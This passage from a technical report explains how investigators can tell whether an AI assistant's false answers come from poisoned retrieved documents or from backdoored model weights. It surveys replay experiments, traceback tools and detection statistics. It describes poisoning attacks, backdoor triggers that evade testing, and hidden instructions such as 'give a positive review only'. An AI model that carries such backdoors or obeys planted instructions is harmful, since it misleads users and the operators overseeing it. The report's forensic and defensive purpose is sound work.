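If the fault is in θ′, it should appear wherever anyone uses that checkpoint (saved version of the weights), even at two companies with unrelated document collections. It should begin when the operator switches to the checkpoint, rather than when the index takes in a new document. However, either company may have weakened the fault by fine-tuning its copy, and some triggers occur in only one setting. For example, a backdoor that responds to a range of network addresses could fire every day at one company and never at the other.

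The fault should also persist when the knowledge base is empty, because θ′ stays the same when c contains only the operator's instructions and the question. The exception is a fault whose trigger arrives in retrieved text. Zhang and colleagues point out that a publisher could stop models from using its pages by adding a trigger that makes them output gibberish. Emptying the knowledge base would then end the gibberish, but the backdoor would still be in the weights.

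A backdoor may stay invisible until its trigger appears. Models with Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor were indistinguishable from clean ones when the trigger was absent. One of Souly and colleagues' backdoored models scored within one percentage point of the original on all eight standard tests they ran. They also found that, after some further training on clean text, strings resembling the trigger rarely set off the behaviour, so an investigator who guesses the trigger almost correctly may still miss the backdoor.

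A general shift is easier to find, since anyone who asks about the subject can encounter it. Rewording the question should make little difference, though translating it may make more. Churina and colleagues trained their models on false statements in English. When asked the same questions in Russian, the models also gave fewer correct answers than before, but they gave the planted answer less consistently than in English and gave more ambiguous answers.

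### Ordinary faults with the same signs

An error that a model learned from honest data would also appear wherever the checkpoint is used, and would remain when the knowledge base is empty. *Generative AI and health misinformation* describes how models repeat vaccine scepticism and claims for alternative cancer treatments from their training data, and add scientific-sounding explanations of their own. Someone reading such answers could not tell whether the claims came from a campaign like the one Alber and colleagues simulated or from years of sincere posts on health forums.

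Slight biases are even harder to interpret. Graf and colleagues' clean models favoured the side that the attack would have promoted in 51.3% to 56.5% of tests, depending on their size and training. The smallest clean model had the highest rate after fine-tuning, exceeding the 54.0% rate of the largest model with 0.1% of its training tokens poisoned. A slight preference for Boeing over Airbus is therefore weak evidence of tampering unless the investigator can compare the model with a clean one of the same size and training.

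Hallucination, in which a model makes up a plausible answer without any basis, can also continue when the knowledge base is empty. It may even become more common, because the model no longer has a document to copy from. Asking the same question many times can help distinguish a guess from a learned answer. If the financial assistant has no documents and gives a different cash flow figure on each run, it is probably guessing. If it gives the same wrong figure in 90 runs out of 100, it more likely learned the figure somewhere, although a model can also repeat a guess, especially when the operator has reduced sampling randomness.

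Even a fault that depends on one word may be accidental. Suppose two companies are called ACME and only one appears often in the training data. The assistant might give that company's figures whenever a user types the name, but answer correctly when the user describes the other company without naming it. To an investigator, the name would look like a trigger. Training changes θ by the same rule whether a page is forged or contains an honest mistake, so evidence of tampering has to come from outside the answers, for instance from the training data or a clean copy of the model.

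## Changing the context and the weights separately

In controlled replay, an investigator who has a clean copy of the model reruns a recorded question, changing either the context or the weights and keeping everything else the same. If the false cash flow figure disappears when the investigator removes a planted press release, the error depended on that text. If it disappears when the clean model answers instead, the error depended on the suspect weights. Some faults need both, so the investigator should try every combination of context and weights.

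### Four combinations

Let θ₁ be the suspect weights and θ₀ the weights of a reference model, a version that the investigator believes nobody has tampered with. Let c₁ be the context saved from the bad answer and c₀ a clean version of it. That makes four cells:

| | Clean context | Suspect context |
|---|---|---|
| Reference weights | A(θ₀, c₀) | A(θ₀, c₁) |
| Suspect weights | A(θ₁, c₀) | A(θ₁, c₁) |

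A(θ, c) is the attack success rate, here the share of runs that give the false answer someone complained about. Nobody has to have established yet that there was an attack. The investigator then works out three quantities:

context effect = A(θ₀, c₁) − A(θ₀, c₀)

weight effect = A(θ₁, c₀) − A(θ₀, c₀)

interaction = A(θ₁, c₁) − A(θ₁, c₀) − A(θ₀, c₁) + A(θ₀, c₀)

The effect of changing the context, the effect of changing the weights, and the interaction between them add up to the whole difference between the cell where both are suspect and the cell where both are clean. The interaction is the part of that difference that neither change produces alone.

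The saved context already contains the retrieved passages, so the replay doesn't run the retriever. In the earlier formula, r·g + (1 − r)·b, this sets r to 1 for the suspect context and 0 for the clean one, so the investigator measures g and b directly. A tampered retriever will therefore look like a context effect, and the investigator has to examine the retriever separately to learn why it chose the passage.

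### Three invented cases

Suppose an investigator runs the financial assistant 200 times in each cell. The rates below are invented, and the effects are in percentage points.

| Case | θ₀, c₀ | θ₀, c₁ | θ₁, c₀ | θ₁, c₁ | Context effect | Weight effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted page | 2% | 71% | 3% | 74% | 69 | 1 | 2 |
| Altered weights | 2% | 3% | 80% | 81% | 1 | 78 | 0 |
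| Both needed | 2% | 4% | 3% | 88% | 2 | 1 | 83 |

If the planted page is the cause, the reference model gives the false figure almost as often as the suspect model does when it reads the page, so the operator should remove the page. If altered weights are the cause, the suspect model gives the false figure whatever it reads, though this could still be an honest mistake rather than tampering. In the last case, neither the page nor the altered weights have much effect alone, as one would expect if the page contained the trigger for a backdoor.

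Random sampling also produces differences between cells. For two rates p₁ and p₀, each from n runs, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference is

(p₁ − p₀) ± 1.96 √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₀(1 − p₀)/n ]

For the context effect of the planted page, this gives

0.69 ± 1.96 √[ (0.71 × 0.29)/200 + (0.02 × 0.98)/200 ] ≈ 0.69 ± 0.07

The interval runs from about 62 to 76 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The weight effect in the same case is 1 point, with an interval from −2 to 4, so the true effect may be zero or small. The interaction is even less certain, at 2 points plus or minus 9, because it depends on all four rates. With 200 runs per cell, the investigator would almost certainly detect an interaction of 83 points but could easily miss one of 5. Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many runs.

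These intervals assume that the runs are independent. If the investigator asks 20 questions ten times each, answers to the same question will tend to agree, so the true uncertainty will be larger than the formula gives. Asking 200 differently worded questions once each, using the same list in every cell, avoids most of this problem.

An interaction can also be negative. Suppose a model gives the false figure 2% of the time with neither the planted page nor the altered weights, 90% with either one alone, and 99% with both. Because the rate cannot exceed 100%, the two effects cannot fully add up, and the interaction is −79 points. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) reports a negative interaction between defences rather than attacks. The researchers tested all eight combinations of three defences on a poisoned RAG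 system. The retrieval defence raised accuracy by 43.5 points alone, but by only 14.8 points alongside a generation-stage defence that withheld many correct answers, an interaction of −28.7 points. Testing the retrieval defence in only one of these settings would have given a poor idea of its value in the other.

Some methods divide the interaction between the causes. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reruns one step of an agent's work, measures the shift in outcomes, and uses Shapley values to handle interactions. A Shapley value averages a change's effect over every possible order of making the changes. With two changes, each gets its own effect plus half the interaction, so the "both needed" case would give 43.5 points to the context and 42.5 to the weights. These figures look like two moderate causes even though neither does much without the other, so the four rates are more useful for choosing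 a repair.

### Choosing a clean context

Deleting every retrieved passage removes the suspect claim, but it also shortens the context and may leave the model nothing to answer from, so a smaller edit is easier to interpret. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a replay that keeps an agent's earlier steps fixed, edits only the context visible at one decision, and compares the same number of samples from each version. Rerunning the whole task would be harder to interpret because later steps can diverge for reasons unrelated to the edit.

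Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, list four kinds of edit. Applied to the financial assistant, they are:

- correcting the false figure where it stands
- replacing the suspect passage with harmless text of the same length
- keeping the words but attributing them to a different source
- inserting the suspect passage into a context that gave correct answers.

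A model can respond differently to the same text depending on its source. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which researchers placed a wrong claim, word for word, in a model's own reasoning or in a message from a user, a tool or a memory. The rate at which models openly corrected the claim differed by 23 to 93 percentage points between sources. An investigator who pastes a retrieved passage into the user's message may therefore get a different result than the original system did.

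A clean context that contains the correct figure can also hide a fault in the weights, because the altered model may copy the right answer. The investigator should run the clean cells twice, once with ACME's genuine documents and once with no document about its cash flow. If the false figure appears only in the runs without such a document, the weights make the model likely to produce it, but the genuine documents usually prevent this.

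### Checking that the replay matches the original

Before comparing the cells, the investigator should run θ₁ on c₁, with both unchanged, and see whether the fault returns. If it doesn't, the record is probably missing something. For an assistant that answers one question from a few passages, the saved text and sampling settings may be enough to reproduce the fault. An agent also depends on databases, tools, the clock and random number generators.

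Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who blames an agent's behaviour on something in its history needs to rerun the agent with only that thing changed, and to check separately that an unedited replay matches the live run. They tested the second requirement on 24 saved states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. A fixed set of rules chose the actions, so no language model added randomness. They restored each state five times, and the five copies always agreed with one another but differed from the live run in 9 of the 24 states at a 5% tool failure rate, and in 20 at a 20% rate.

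The snapshots had left out the random number generator's position in its sequence. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored that position, every copy matched the live run. Someone who had compared the copies only with one another would have trusted a wrong replay. The final grades never differed, so comparing only the grades would have missed the problem too. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether such mismatches change a language model's behavior.

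Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, found the same kind of gap in 71 failed agent runs from AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps. They reran the recorded code without calling a model again. They matched the printed output, database changes and test result in 42 of the runs using the settings declared for the original runs. Resetting the random number generator before every step raised this to 68.

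Most of the difference was in the printed text, such as messages about expired login tokens. When Liu and Lu ignored the text and compared only the databases and test results, the two methods matched 66 and 70 cases. The text could still matter, because a live agent might read a changed message and act differently.

Matching text can also conceal a difference. In one case, two replays sent the same request for a password reset code and got the same response, but wrote different rows to the database. The difference disappeared when Liu and Lu aligned the random number generators. They also recorded each comparison as a match, a difference or unknown, so that a replay that ran out of computing resources did not count as a mismatch. An investigator filling in the four cells should likewise record a missing result as unknown rather than as a rate of zero.

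### Random sampling and silent version changes

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, distinguish two sources of randomness in hosted models. One is deliberate sampling, which operators control through the temperature setting. The other is variation in the probabilities themselves, which depend on what other requests the server is processing and which hardware it uses. When Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the letter "x" over two weeks, the probabilities of its possible replies fluctuated around their averages.

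Exact replay of a hosted model may therefore be impossible, in which case the investigator has to compare how often each answer appears over repeated runs. The replay should use the same settings as the original system, because setting the temperature to zero could hide the false figure. If the assistant normally gives the false figure in 40% of runs and the true one in 60%, at zero temperature it might give the true one nearly every time.

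The order of the runs also matters. If the investigator tests the clean context on Monday and the suspect context on Friday, and the provider updates the model on Wednesday, the update would look like an effect of the context. Alternating between the test conditions spreads any such change across all of them.

These updates are common enough to plan for. Chauvin and colleagues sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints (addresses at which providers serve models) for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public. Their method compares the probabilities of a single token and can detect one step of fine-tuning, but it can't distinguish new weights from new hardware or software. When they asked providers about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two did not reply.

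In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) collected 69,600 responses from six OpenAI model names over two months. Each response came with a "system fingerprint", a code that OpenAI supplies to identify the configuration behind it. Each name had between 37 and 223 different fingerprints, including names that referred to a dated version. The code can change with the serving software or hardware, so 223 fingerprints do not imply 223 sets of weights. Chauvin and colleagues detected no changes at the 19 OpenAI endpoints they watched, which fits this explanation, although they did so in a different period.

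A provider may also send some requests to a different model under the same name. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports an outside test that needed only a few hundred requests to detect when 10% of them were substituted this way. The test avoided false alarms on 26 endpoints run by honest providers, even though such providers serve the same model in different ways. An investigator could run this kind of test before and after the replay.

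### Reference models and hidden instructions

A reference model should differ from the suspect one only in the possible tampering. The best choices are a checkpoint saved just before the suspicious training run or, if the operator downloaded the model from an unofficial source, the official copy. An older or newer release is a poor substitute. In Zhurekbay and colleagues' tests on Natural Questions, direct injection succeeded 51 percentage points more often against GPT-5.2 than against GPT-4o. If the false answers never appeared without the planted passage, an investigator who used GPT-4o as the reference for GPT-5.2 would find a 51-point interaction, even with no sign that anyone had tampered with either model.

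The reference version may also have the fault. If the developer trained both versions on the same poisoned pages, each might give the false answer 80% of the time with the clean context and 81% with the suspect context. The context effect would then be 1 point and the weight effect zero. The 80% rate for the reference version with the clean context would be a warning sign, but it would not appear if the fault were a backdoor and the clean runs lacked its trigger.

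A tester can also mistake hidden instructions for tampering with the weights. The operator's system prompt, s in the earlier notation, is part of the context, but outsiders usually can't see or remove it. A false claim in s would reach every user and persist with an empty knowledge base, just like a fault in the weights. According to Chauvin and colleagues, the version of Grok on X ran with a modified system prompt in three incidents in 2025. Two were blamed on rogue employees and one on a bad update. A tester who could change only the question and the retrieved pages might have concluded that someone had retrained the model.

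A product that always searches the web creates a similar problem, because nobody outside the company can run it with a clean context. Asking the model not to search is unreliable, because the software may add results anyway. The results may also change between runs, so a cell meant to use one context may use several.

### What zero false answers can show

Suppose the suspect model never gives the false figure in n runs with a clean context. If its true rate is p, the chance of seeing no false answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

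(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The bound is 1.5% with 200 runs, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs.

The bound applies only to prompts like those tried, so 3,000 correct answers can't rule out a backdoor whose trigger was in none of those prompts. More runs without the trigger help very little. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), poisoned models took the hidden action in at most 0.04% of samples when the trigger was absent. At that rate, an investigator would need about 7,500 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the action at least once.

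Replaying a real complaint has an advantage over inventing test questions, because a complete record should contain any trigger that caused the bad answer. If the trigger was the date or the user's network address, a replay from the investigator's office with today's date could leave it out. A trigger in the user's question is present in all four cells and produces a weight effect, while one in a retrieved passage is present only with c₁ and produces an interaction.

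### Who can fill each cell

Few investigators can run the whole experiment. What each can do depends on access to the saved context and to the weights:

| Investigator | Suspect weights, suspect context | Suspect weights, clean context | Both reference cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside tester | By asking again, while the fault lasts | If search and memory can be turned off | With a trusted public copy of the model |
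| Deployer | From saved requests | Yes | With a trusted earlier or official copy |
| Developer | If the deployer shares the context | Yes | With a clean checkpoint |

Ristea and Mavroudis point out that an outside tester sees only the answers, public documentation, and whatever technical details the provider supplies. Some providers also sell direct access to the model without search, so the tester can ask the question with the suspect page pasted in and again without it. These two tests fill both cells for the suspect model only if the provider uses the same weights and hidden instructions in both products, which the tester can't confirm. It is also worth trying the page on an unrelated open model. If that model repeats the false figure, the page alone can mislead a model, although the original answer may still have had another cause.

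Ristea and Mavroudis discuss using protected hardware to sign each response, along with a record of the weights and configuration that produced it. Outsiders could then check, without seeing the weights, that two cells used the same system. This approach requires the provider's cooperation and, they say, key-management systems that AI services do not yet have.

A deployer, such as the company that runs the financial assistant, controls the documents but may rent the model. It can compare the suspect model's answers with and without the planted page, but the result can mislead. Adding the page raises the rate of false answers from 3% to 74% in the invented "planted page" case, and from 3% to 88% in the "both needed" case. Deleting the page lowers the rate to 3% in both cases, but in the second it leaves a backdoor in the model. The deployer needs a reference model to tell the two cases apart.

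The developer, by contrast, has the old checkpoints but not the deployer's documents, which may be confidential. Often the deployer will have to send the saved context to the developer, or the developer will have to lend the deployer a reference model. If no clean checkpoint exists, the developer can retrain the model without the suspect data, but this is expensive.

### Controlled replay in production

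Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) describe in *CARE* how Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, uses controlled replay on ordinary failures of its customer-service agent for food orders. They retrain the agent's model on its own mistakes, so if they blamed the model for a broken tool, retraining would teach it to work around the tool.

After a separate review confirms a failure, Jiang and colleagues gather the conversation, the tool results, the instructions in force and any recent changes to them. Where feasible, they then replay the case, independently varying the model, the written procedures and prompt, and the tools or surrounding software. This divides the context into instructions and tool results, so testing every combination would take eight conditions instead of four. Only failures caused by the model become training data. The others go to whoever maintains the faulty part.

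In one of their cases, a customer had paid for a dessert order that was never confirmed. The agent looked up an older order from a different restaurant and, after the customer corrected it, showed the old order again. The tool that identifies orders had returned the old order again, so it is difficult to tell whether the mistake came from the tool, the model or both. Replaying the conversation with the tool returning the right order would show whether the model still got it wrong.

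Jiang and colleagues label a failure "multi-cause or unknown" when they can't isolate its cause, and they do not train on it. They also warn against blaming a change in the instructions just because it happened at about the same time as the failure. The rate of confirmed failures in their offline test fell from 6.42% to 1.97% over five rounds of retraining. The drop doesn't show that the replays identified causes correctly, because the surrounding software also changed between rounds and Jiang and colleagues do not report how accurate their attributions were.

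Their agent's failures were also not designed to escape the test, whereas an attacker can choose a trigger that a replay is likely to omit. This makes the "unknown" label even more useful in a security investigation. A deployer who finds rates of 3% and 88% but has no reference model should record that the false answer depended on the retrieved page and that the weights' contribution is unknown.

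## Finding the passage responsible

A replay that swaps one whole context for another can show that a false answer depended on the retrieved text, but not which passage caused it. An investigator can read through five passages to find the cause, but reading may not be enough when there are fifty, or when a false cash flow figure looks as plausible as the true one. The investigator then needs traceback, which means finding the passages in the context that caused a given output.

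### What to record

Traceback depends on records the operator must start keeping before anything goes wrong. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) presents a traceback tool called RAGCharacter. Its first stage answers questions as usual and logs, for each answer, the question, the output, the document identifiers, the points where the software split the documents, and the exact text that went into the prompt. The exact text matters because the software may leave out some retrieved passages, so a list of search results may not match what the model received.

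An investigator who also wants to know how a passage got in needs further records:

| Record | What the investigator loses without it |
|---|---|
| The exact prompt and sampling settings | The ability to replay the answer, and certainty about which passages the model read |
| All the search results, with ranks and scores | Any sign of how easily a planted passage won its place, or of similar passages just below the cut-off |
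| A dated copy of the index | The text itself, if someone has since edited or withdrawn the page |
| Who added each document, from where and when | The route by which the passage got in, and most evidence about who put it there |

A document identifier is a poor substitute for the text, because the page it refers to can change. If an attacker alters a page on Monday and restores the original on Wednesday, an investigator who looks it up on Friday will find nothing wrong. When the assistant searches the live web, the operator has to save each page's text when the search tool fetches it.

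### Testing passages by removal

The obvious method is to remove one passage, see how much less likely the false answer becomes, put the passage back and move on to the next. For a passage Tᵢ and a false answer y, this "leave-one-out" score is

sᵢ = p(y | q, c; θ) − p(y | q, c without Tᵢ; θ)

This works if only one passage supports the false answer. If an attacker has planted five that make the same claim, the other four still support it when one is removed. Suppose the false answer has a probability of 0.95 with all five and 0.94 with any four. Each planted passage then scores only 0.01, and a harmless passage could score as much by chance.

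Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, measured how much this matters. They used the PoisonedRAG attack, with five planted texts per question, and retrieved 50 passages for a Llama model with 8 billion weights. Every method had to name the same number of passages. The table gives the percentage of named passages that were planted, and the range of average times across the three collections:

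| Method | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave one out | 24 | 27 | 34 | 19–33 |
| Ask the model to cite its sources | 74 | 68 | 61 | 1 |
| Try each passage alone | 87 | 77 | 75 | 2 |
| Shapley values | 82 | 75 | 71 | 108–152 |
| ContextCite | 83 | 74 | 74 | 102–180 |
| TracLLM | 89 | 80 | 78 | 96–144 |

Asking the model to cite its sources is quick, but an attacker can plant instructions that make it cite the wrong ones. When Wang and colleagues planted instructions in long documents, rather than false claims in a knowledge base, only 21% to 25% of the passages the model cited were planted.

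Trying each passage alone avoids the problem of duplicates, since the other planted passages are absent. It fails when the false answer needs two passages together, as in Dahal and Xiong's split-knowledge attack. Shapley values can handle both cases. Here they average each passage's effect over many random orders of adding the passages. ContextCite instead removes random sets of passages and fits a simple model to estimate how much each passage contributed. Both methods need hundreds of runs to work well with a long context.

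TracLLM saves time by testing passages in groups. To find five passages among 200, it splits them into eight groups of 25 and scores each group, for instance with Shapley values. It keeps the five highest-scoring groups, halves them, scores the ten new groups, and repeats until each group holds one passage. Some passages raise the probability only when another particular passage is already present, so TracLLM averages only the largest increases (the top fifth, for example). It also combines several scoring methods by taking each passage's highest score.

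In these tests, TracLLM achieved only two or three percentage points higher precision than trying each passage alone, and it took roughly 50 to 80 times as long. The tests favoured the simpler method because each PoisonedRAG text can usually produce the false answer by itself. It therefore makes sense to try the passages one at a time first, and to use TracLLM if none reproduces the false answer.

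### Reading the attention weights

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a later tool from the same group, avoids most of these reruns by using the model's attention weights. As a language model writes each token, these weights set how much each earlier token contributes to the calculation. (They are not part of θ, because the model computes them afresh for every text.) A passage that shaped the answer should receive a lot of attention, but the paper reports two problems with averaging the attention each passage receives. Attention tends to collect on a few tokens, such as full stops, so the average over a whole passage is noisy. And when several planted passages support the same answer, attention spreads across them and each one's share falls, so the duplicates that defeat leave-one-out also weaken averaging.

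AttnTrace averages attention over only the tokens in each passage that receive the most. It also repeats the calculation on random subsets of the passages, so that fewer duplicates compete at once. On HotpotQA, 95% of the passages it identified were planted, compared with 80% for TracLLM, and it took about 10 seconds per answer, compared with more than 100 for TracLLM. Wang and colleagues used the same attack, number of passages and default model as in the TracLLM tests, so the results are directly comparable.

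The method needs access to the model's internal calculations, which companies that sell closed models do not provide. Wang and colleagues suggest using an open model as a stand-in. That should work for a passage that would mislead most models, but it could easily miss one that triggers a backdoor in the suspect model, because the stand-in does not have that backdoor.

### Searching the knowledge base

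TracLLM and AttnTrace examine only the passages in the prompt, so they can't find other planted texts that would move up the retrieval rankings after a deletion. Two tools from a group led by Baolei Zhang at Nankai University also search lower-ranked passages.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, introduced RAGForensics, which starts from a question and the wrong answer that a user reported. It works as follows:

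1. The retriever returns the five passages closest to the question.
2. A language model reads each passage and judges whether it pushes towards the reported answer, regardless of whether the answer is true.
3. The software sets aside every passage that gets a "yes" and retrieves again from the rest.
4. The loop stops once five passages have received a "no".

Zhang and colleagues tested it on 50 wrong answers for each combination of three attacks and three collections, with GPT-4o-mini as both generator and judge. It classified 97.4% to 99.6% of passages correctly, wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of clean ones, and missed at most 3.2% of planted ones.

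The judge's question can't distinguish a forgery from an honest mistake. If ACME published a cash flow figure and later corrected it, the original announcement would also support the old figure, so the judge would answer "yes". The tests mixed planted texts with ordinary passages, few of which would have supported the attacker's answer, so the low false alarm rate doesn't show how the tool would handle an outdated filing.

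The group's later tool, RAGOrigin, replaces this judgement with a set of scores. As Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, describe it, RAGOrigin first ranks the whole knowledge base by similarity to the question and divides the ranking into groups of five. It gives the generator one group at a time and checks whether the wrong answer comes back, stopping when half of the groups tried so far have failed to produce it. All the passages in these groups become suspects. Each suspect u then gets three scores:

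- ES(u), the similarity between the passage's vector and the question's
- SC(u), how well a small language model can predict the words of the question after reading the passage
- GC(u), how well the same small model can predict the wrong answer after reading the passage and the question.

The software puts the three scores on a common scale, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, and averages them:

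RS(u) = (ES′(u) + SC′(u) + GC′(u)) / 3

Finally, a clustering algorithm sorts the suspect texts into two groups by RS, and RAGOrigin labels the higher-scoring group as poisoned. Nobody has to set a threshold or guess how many texts the attacker planted.

Zhang and colleagues ran both tools on the same wrong answers, using nine attacks and five collections. Five of the attacks aimed at a false answer, and four, including Phantom, aimed to make the system refuse to answer. These are the results for Natural Questions:

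| Aim of the attacks | Tool | Clean passages flagged | Planted passages missed | Attack success after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answer | RAGForensics | 4–5% | 0–1% | 0% |
| False answer | RAGOrigin | 0–3% | 0% | 0% |
| Refusal | RAGForensics | 0–2% | 61–80% | 68–93% |
| Refusal | RAGOrigin | 0–1% | 0% | 0% |

The two tools did about equally well when the attacker wanted a false answer, but RAGForensics missed most of the texts meant to cause refusals. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to instructions in those texts that misled the model acting as judge. They had tested RAGForensics against one such trick, a sentence claiming that the passage would lead to the correct answer, and it held up well. An operator should therefore be cautious about claims that a tool resists attackers who know how it works, since such tests cover only the tricks the tool's designers thought of.

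RAGOrigin took about two seconds per case on a machine with eight data-centre GPUs, and cost at most $0.0004 in fees for the outside model. Its accuracy stayed at 98% or above when Zhang and colleagues added ten relevant texts per question to the knowledge base between the wrong answer and the investigation. They didn't test what happens if the attacker removes the planted text before the investigation, in which case a search of the current index wouldn't find it.

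### From passages to words

Deleting a passage also deletes any accurate text in it. An attacker who can edit a genuine report may change only one sentence, and the rest may be the best source the system has. RAGCharacter therefore looks for the characters responsible. Once someone reports a bad answer, it goes back to the log, masks stretches of text that might be responsible while leaving the surrounding words in place, and runs the prompt again. If the false answer disappears, it depended on the masked words under the logged conditions.

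Cui and Liu tested RAGCharacter on two collections, five kinds of attack and six language models. They report that it struck the best balance in their benchmark between finding the right words and not marking too many others. But it examines only text that went into the prompt, so an operator would still need a wider search to find planted passages that the retriever ranked lower.

### Which scores can be compared

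RAGOrigin's 99% accuracy and TracLLM's 89% precision on Natural Questions measure different things, so they aren't directly comparable. RAGOrigin determines how many passages to flag, and its accuracy counts the clean passages it correctly leaves unflagged. TracLLM flags a fixed number of passages out of 50. If it has to flag five and only one is planted, at least four of the five will be clean, however well it works.

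Accuracy can also make a method look better than it is. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a filter for high-perplexity text missed every PoisonedRAG passage on Natural Questions. It was still 57% accurate, because slightly more than half of the suspect texts were clean and it flagged none of them.

Both groups tested ContextCite against PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions. It found 83% of the planted texts in the tests by Wang and colleagues, but only 67% in those by Zhang and colleagues. This 16-point gap suggests that small differences between the scores of tools tested in separate papers mean little.

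### Tools that always name a culprit

All these tools work only after someone has noticed a bad answer. An attacker could exploit this by reporting a correct answer as wrong, which could lead the operator to delete the legitimate documents behind it, so Zhang and colleagues recommend that a person check the report first. Neither of the Nankai tools can trace attacks meant only to cause random errors, because there is no single wrong answer to search for.

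Most of the tools also assume that the cause lies in the retrieved text. Wang and colleagues prove that TracLLM with Shapley values will find every responsible passage if it is allowed to name enough passages. The proof assumes that the model gives the false answer only when the responsible passages are in the context (all of them in one version, at least one in the other). A tampered model that gives the false answer even with an empty context breaks this assumption, but TracLLM would still return its fixed number of passages.

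RAGOrigin has a similar weakness, because it always labels the higher-scoring cluster as poisoned. Two of its three scores measure how well a passage fits the question, not how it affects the answer. So if the financial assistant's weights were at fault and every document in its knowledge base were genuine, ACME's real cash flow statement would probably rank near the top. An operator who trusted the label would then delete the best evidence against the false figure.

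Controlled replay should therefore come before traceback, or at least confirm its result. A first check that takes little compute is to score an empty passage along with the real ones. If the model is as likely to give the false answer after the empty passage as after the top-ranked one, the ranking has not identified a cause. Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest asking the model the question with no passages and checking whether it gives the same wrong answer. This identified 97% of the ordinary errors they collected from systems that nobody had attacked. That figure doesn't measure how often the check would wrongly dismiss a real attack, which could happen if the model had also learned the false claim in training.

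Zhang and colleagues propose a different check for RAGForensics. The operator removes the flagged passages, asks again, and concludes that there was no attack if the wrong answer persists. This is unsafe because the wrong answer will also persist if the tool missed the planted passages. In the later tests on Natural Questions, Phantom still succeeded 90% of the time after the operator removed everything RAGForensics flagged. The check would have wrongly found no attack in most of those tests.

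### Removal as repair and as a test

Removing a passage can both fix the answer and test the diagnosis, but these are easier to judge if the operator does them separately. The test should use the saved prompt, as in controlled replay. If the false figure becomes rare when the operator removes the passage and returns to its old rate when the operator puts the passage back, something else is less likely to have changed in the meantime.

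The operator makes the repair in the live index. Before deleting anything, the operator should save the passage with its source, date and upload record, since these may be the only evidence of how it got in. After the deletion, the operator should ask the original question, several reworded versions of it, and some questions that the assistant used to answer correctly from the same document. If the answers to this last group get worse, the operator can restore the document and remove only the false sentence.

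If the page is outdated but not malicious, deleting it may be the wrong repair. For errors that no attacker caused, Zhang and colleagues describe how an operator can add an accurate text, along with wording that ensures the retriever will select it. For the financial assistant, the added text could be a short note giving ACME's revised figure and the date of the revision.

### From a responsible passage to an attack

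A traceback tool can correctly identify the passage responsible for an answer even when nobody attacked the system. Google's AI search summaries once recommended adding glue to pizza sauce to stop the cheese from sliding off. Wang and colleagues trace this advice to a Reddit comment that the system had retrieved. The comment caused the answer, but it was a joke for other Reddit users, and there is no sign that its author meant to influence a language model.

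The form of a passage is also weak evidence of intent. A PoisonedRAG text repeats the user's question and then answers it, but so does an ordinary FAQ page, and a corrective note that an operator adds to its own index may look much the same. To show intent, an investigator has to look at who wrote the passage, when it appeared, whether similar passages appeared with it and whether anyone tried to hide it.

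Timing is most useful when the operator has old copies of the page. If the only change to a page replaced ACME's cash flow figure with a false one, and was reversed after the assistant had repeated the false figure, it is hard to believe that the change was an honest correction. If ACME later revised the figure, there is an innocent explanation, and the company's filings would show the revision.

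Several pages making the same false claim may come from a coordinated campaign, or from websites copying one mistaken news report. Honest copies tend to name or quote their source, so an investigator can often trace them to it. An innocent explanation is less likely when the pages make the claim in different words, cite nothing, and were posted in the same week from newly created accounts.

Concealment is usually the strongest of these signs, especially when the hidden text addresses a language model. Wang and colleagues cite an investigation by the newspaper Nikkei, which found that researchers from 14 universities had hidden instructions such as "give a positive review only" in their papers, sometimes in white or very small text. A human reader would have no use for such an instruction, so it is hard to see an honest reason for including it.

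An investigator trying to find out who added the text can also start with the people named on the paper. For a document in a knowledge base, there may be only an upload log. If the upload came from an employee's account, the operator still has to find out whether the employee or someone else with the password uploaded it.

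## Finding evidence in the weights and the training data

When a controlled replay shows that a false answer depends on the weights, the investigator has no passage to read or delete. The weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can identify a single one that stores a fact such as ACME's cash flow. The checks an investigator can run depend on access. To confirm that a model file is the official one, the investigator needs only the file and a published record. Seeing what changed between two versions requires a clean earlier copy, and tracing a fault to its source usually requires the training data. A company that rents its model over the internet has none of these and has to ask the provider.

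### Checking the file

A cryptographic hash is a short string that software calculates from a file's contents. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and there is no known practical way to make a different file with the same hash. If the publisher lists the hash of the official download, the operator can calculate the hash of its own copy and compare the two. An attacker who can replace the file on a website may also be able to replace the hash beside it, so some publishers add a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a private key can produce. A record of the model's origin lists what went into making it, such as the base model, the datasets and the training code.

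A hash mismatch proves that the two files differ, not that someone tampered with the model. Operators often compress weights to save memory, which changes the hash. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) describes a copy of a model with different weights and exactly the same outputs, made by reordering and rescaling the model's internal units.

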